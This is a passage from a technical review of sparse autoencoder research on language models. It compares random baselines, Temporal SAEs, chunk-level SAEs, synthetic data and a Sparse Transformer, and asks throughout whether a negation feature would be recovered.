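A feature that responds only to " not" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of about 1.39. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, so their features stayed close to single tokens. This difference is the paper's most useful result for telling learned features from features that only reflect the input.

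Entropy doesn't measure meaning, though, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. The meaningless vectors in the control had consistently high entropy. A feature that activated on a list of negative words would score well, but one that activated only on the full stop ending a denial of an event would score 0.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

A later paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. It tested three random baselines, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. One fixed the decoder directions at random values, and another did the same for the encoder. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The baselines nearly matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability.

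The closest matches to normal SAEs mostly come from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than its name suggests. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, almost any target direction is nearly at right angles to a random starting direction. A direction can therefore keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its start and still reach 0.6 with the target, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The soft-frozen version's encoder is also free to learn. The stricter baselines did noticeably worse. With one type of SAE, the share of variance explained was 0.85 after normal training and 0.79 for the soft-frozen version, but only 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder. With another type, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7 when the encoder was frozen.

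Good scores therefore require some learning, but less than one might hope. The researchers describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a judgment on SAEs themselves.

### Rewarding features that persist

Changing the SAE training while keeping the model fixed tests more directly whether the training is at fault, and Bhalla and colleagues did this with Temporal SAEs. They consider the possibility that language models don't encode much meaning, but think it more likely that ordinary SAEs fail to find the meaning that is there.

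An ordinary SAE treats each token's vector as a separate example. Temporal SAEs rely on Bhalla and colleagues' assumption that meaning changes more slowly than grammar from token to token. The first 20% of a Temporal SAE's roughly 16,000 features are "high-level", meant to capture what stays stable across tokens, and the rest are "low-level".

The loss has two parts. The first asks for two reconstructions of the token's vector $x_t$:

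$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\,\text{high}} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\,\text{all}} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_t^{\,\text{high}}$ uses only the high-level features and $\hat{x}_t^{\,\text{all}}$ uses every feature. The high-level features have to reconstruct as much as they can alone, and the low-level ones reconstruct the remainder.

The second part rewards agreement between neighbours. A training batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens, shuffled so that they come from many texts. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the list of high-level activations at the later token of pair $i$, $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ the list at the earlier token, and $s$ their cosine similarity. Then

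$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

A second term of the same form uses the earlier token to identify the later one. The full loss adds both terms to the reconstruction loss with equal weight.

This term is low when a token's high-level features resemble those of its neighbour more than those of tokens from elsewhere. In a batch of two pairs, a token with a similarity of 0.9 to its neighbour and 0.1 to the token from the other pair has a loss of about 0.37. If the high-level features never changed, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Comparing tokens across pairs therefore stops the SAE from meeting the persistence requirement with features that are always on.

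### What Temporal SAEs recover

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with two other kinds of SAE. One of these, the Matryoshka SAE, also reconstructs the vector once from a first group of features and once from all of them, but its training doesn't reward agreement between neighbouring tokens.

The test texts were multiple-choice exam questions. For each of the last 20 tokens of a question, probes predicted the question's subject (such as European history), which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. Some probes used only 1, 5, 10 or 20 features, and others used all of them. Temporal SAEs did significantly better than the other SAEs on subject and question, with little or no loss on part of speech. The pattern held for both models and for two other text collections.

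The models were the same, so the gain in detecting a text's subject must come from how the SAEs were trained. But probes limited to a few features favour SAEs that concentrate information, so their results don't show whether the ordinary SAEs had lost the subject or spread it over more features. In GPT-2 Small, texts on one topic cluster together when one compares all their features at once, which suggests that spreading is at least part of the explanation.

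Identifying which question a token came from is a less impressive result, because the task is nearly the same as the training objective. An SAE trained to give neighbouring tokens similar features should be good at recognising tokens from the same text. This may also help the probe identify a question's subject if tokens from the same question appear in both its training and test data.

Variations on the method in Pythia-160M show the drawbacks of rewarding persistence. The table gives the change in accuracy, compared with the normal Temporal SAE, for probes that use five features.

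| Change in training | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward similarity without comparing to other texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Pair each token with a random one of the preceding 24 or so | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make 50% of features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Make 10% of features high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

When the paired tokens are further apart, the SAE gets better at recognising the text and worse at recognising the part of speech. Requiring more persistence seems to reduce the local information the SAE captures.

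The division between the two groups isn't clean either. In two-dimensional plots, the high-level features cluster by subject and the low-level ones by part of speech. But according to an appendix, probes detect part-of-speech information equally in both groups. This makes sense, because the high-level features have to reconstruct the whole vector as well as they can, including grammar. A feature in the high-level group therefore doesn't necessarily track meaning.

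Automated label scores would not have shown the improvement. In Pythia-160M, the Temporal SAE scored 0.81, slightly below the other two SAEs, which scored 0.83 and 0.85.

Persistent features can also pick up surface properties of a whole text. Bhalla and colleagues compared pairs of chatbot answers, one of which people had preferred to the other. The rejected answers more strongly activated features labelled "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases", but these differences reflected length, since rejected answers averaged about 49 tokens and preferred ones about 38.

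### Negation doesn't persist

Negation fits the assumption behind Temporal SAEs badly because a denial can end with its clause, as in "She did not open the door, but he opened the window." Bhalla and colleagues did not test negation, so this is an inference from their loss function.

Suppose four high-level features for the topic of a passage are active at 1 on every token, and a high-level negation feature becomes active at 1 on " not". The similarity between " not" and the token before it falls from 1 to $4/(2\sqrt{5})$, or about 0.89, which increases the SAE's loss. The same happens when the negation ends. Two negated sentences from unrelated texts would also now share a feature, which raises their similarity from 0 to 0.2, and the loss penalises similarity between unrelated texts. A feature for plant biology avoids both penalties for most of a passage, since it stays active throughout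 and few other texts share it.

The autoencoder would often achieve the lowest loss by putting negation among the low-level features, alongside the parts of speech. Negation could still be represented there, since the penalty doesn't apply to low-level features. But anyone who took the high-level group to be the model's meanings would miss it.

If a negation feature did end up in the high-level group, it might stay active too long. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, some features remained active after the text changed. They suggest that the model itself may retain earlier context. A negation feature that behaved this way would still mark negation when the text moved from a door that was not opened to a window that was.

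This would be fairly easy to check because the trained Temporal SAEs are public. One could find the features that best separate matched negated and affirmative sentences in Pythia-160M and see which group they belong to.

### One code for a whole passage

Wang and colleagues went further in September 2026 and gave the SAE whole stretches of text instead of single tokens. Their chunk-level SAEs receive the average vector $\mu_A$ of a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs that average. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average $\mu_B$ of the neighbouring chunk:

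$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \mu_A - \hat{y}(\mu_A) \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac12\Big(\lVert \mu_B - \hat{y}(\mu_A) \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \mu_A - \hat{y}(\mu_B) \rVert_2^2\Big)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the SAE's output, and the formulas leave out a scaling factor and a term that revives inactive features. The model processes the two chunks separately, so the vectors for one contain no information from the other. Because neighbouring passages usually share a subject but not their exact words, Cross-Chunk gains little from encoding wording. A third version combines both tasks.

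All the SAEs were trained on the same text and the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B, a far larger model than GPT-2 Small, and had the same number of features. In the census described earlier, Mean-Chunk had about twice as many features with no sufficient surface explanation as the ordinary token-level SAE. With 1,000 features from each, that difference is far too large to be chance, and again it can't come from the model. Still, nearly two thirds of Mean-Chunk's features failed the census test.

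The tests on reasoning are more informative than the census because they use rewritten texts. Wang and colleagues chose one feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, fixed its threshold in advance, then removed the telltale words from new passages but kept the reasoning. For backtracking, Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of the passages, while the ordinary SAE and a Temporal SAE both detected under 5%. Backtracking may not be typical of the five, but a surface detector shouldn't produce a result like Mean-Chunk's.

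The Temporal SAE failed this test even though it had the best detection rate on the original passages. Rewarding persistence across tokens did not stop the feature from depending on its cue words in this test.

Neither chunk-level design looks promising for negation. If a chunk of 64 tokens contains "She did not open the door.", only the five tokens from " not" onwards can carry the denial, and they make up about 8% of the average. It is also hard to tell from the average which of several clauses the "not" belonged to. Cross-Chunk seems even less likely to represent the denial, since knowing that she left one door closed is little help in predicting whether the next passage contains a negation. These are inferences too, as Wang and colleagues did not test negation.

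### Data with known features

In all these experiments, nobody knows which features the model really has. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem by using artificial data. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each vector from about 20 of them. They trained SAEs on these vectors with 3,200 features and the correct level of sparsity.

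In the more realistic version, some directions were about 20,000 times as common as others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, which keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input, recovered 43%. The missing directions were in the data, so here the fault lay entirely with the SAEs.

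The artificial data are probably harder for an SAE than a real model's activations. If the SAE had found directions strictly in order of frequency, the 9% it found would have included none active on less than about 2.6% of inputs. Yet the feature for " not" in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small is active on only 0.224% of tokens, and an SAE found it. Even so, the artificial data show that an SAE can reconstruct vectors fairly well and still miss most of the features behind them.

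### A language model with known parts

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, published in October, offer something between artificial data and an ordinary language model. They trained a five-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. In each layer's feed-forward network (the part that processes each token separately, after attention), only 8 of 8,192 neurons can be active at a time. The output of that network is therefore always

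$$y = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i$$

where $S$ contains the eight active neurons, $a_i$ is a neuron's activation and $v_i$ is its fixed output vector. This is exactly the kind of sum that an SAE looks for, and here the right answer is known.

They trained an SAE on these outputs in the middle layer, with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. Its normalised reconstruction error was only 3.8%, but when they matched each true vector $v_i$ with the closest SAE direction, the average cosine similarity was 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts the network's output from its input, reached 0.709. The transcoder also did better with other sparsity settings and other ways of enforcing sparsity.

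This is the strongest evidence that the fault can lie with the SAE even on real language. The vectors met the SAE's assumptions exactly and the SAE had the right size, yet it still learned different directions. But the experiment covers only the output of one feed-forward network, while most of the SAEs discussed here use the residual stream, where no exact answer is known.

The known parts, the neurons, don't necessarily represent meanings. Korznikov and colleagues report an automated interpretability score of 0.866 for them, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with a similar prediction loss, but such scores can't distinguish a neuron for negation from one for the word "not". The researchers say the neurons specialise in surface syntax, the states of characters and simple storytelling conventions, and that a model this small can't represent abstract reasoning.

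A second experiment shows how spreading can arise. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary feed-forward network with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. About 20 neurons in the smaller network accounted for 80% of the response associated with each original neuron. Each neuron in the smaller network drew 80% of its activity from about 150 original neurons, and one mixed body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. If ordinary small models compress their features in this way, the lack of a negation neuron is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent negation. An SAE is supposed to undo such mixing, so mixing is a weaker explanation for a missing SAE feature.

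Researchers could also use the Sparse Transformer to study negation directly, since negation is common in children's stories. They could run matched sentences through the model and look for a neuron that responds to negation in several wordings. If one exists, an SAE trained on that layer should have a matching feature, and an SAE with features only for "did not" and "never" would be at fault. If no such neuron exists, they could use a probe on the residual stream to check whether the model represents negation in some other form.
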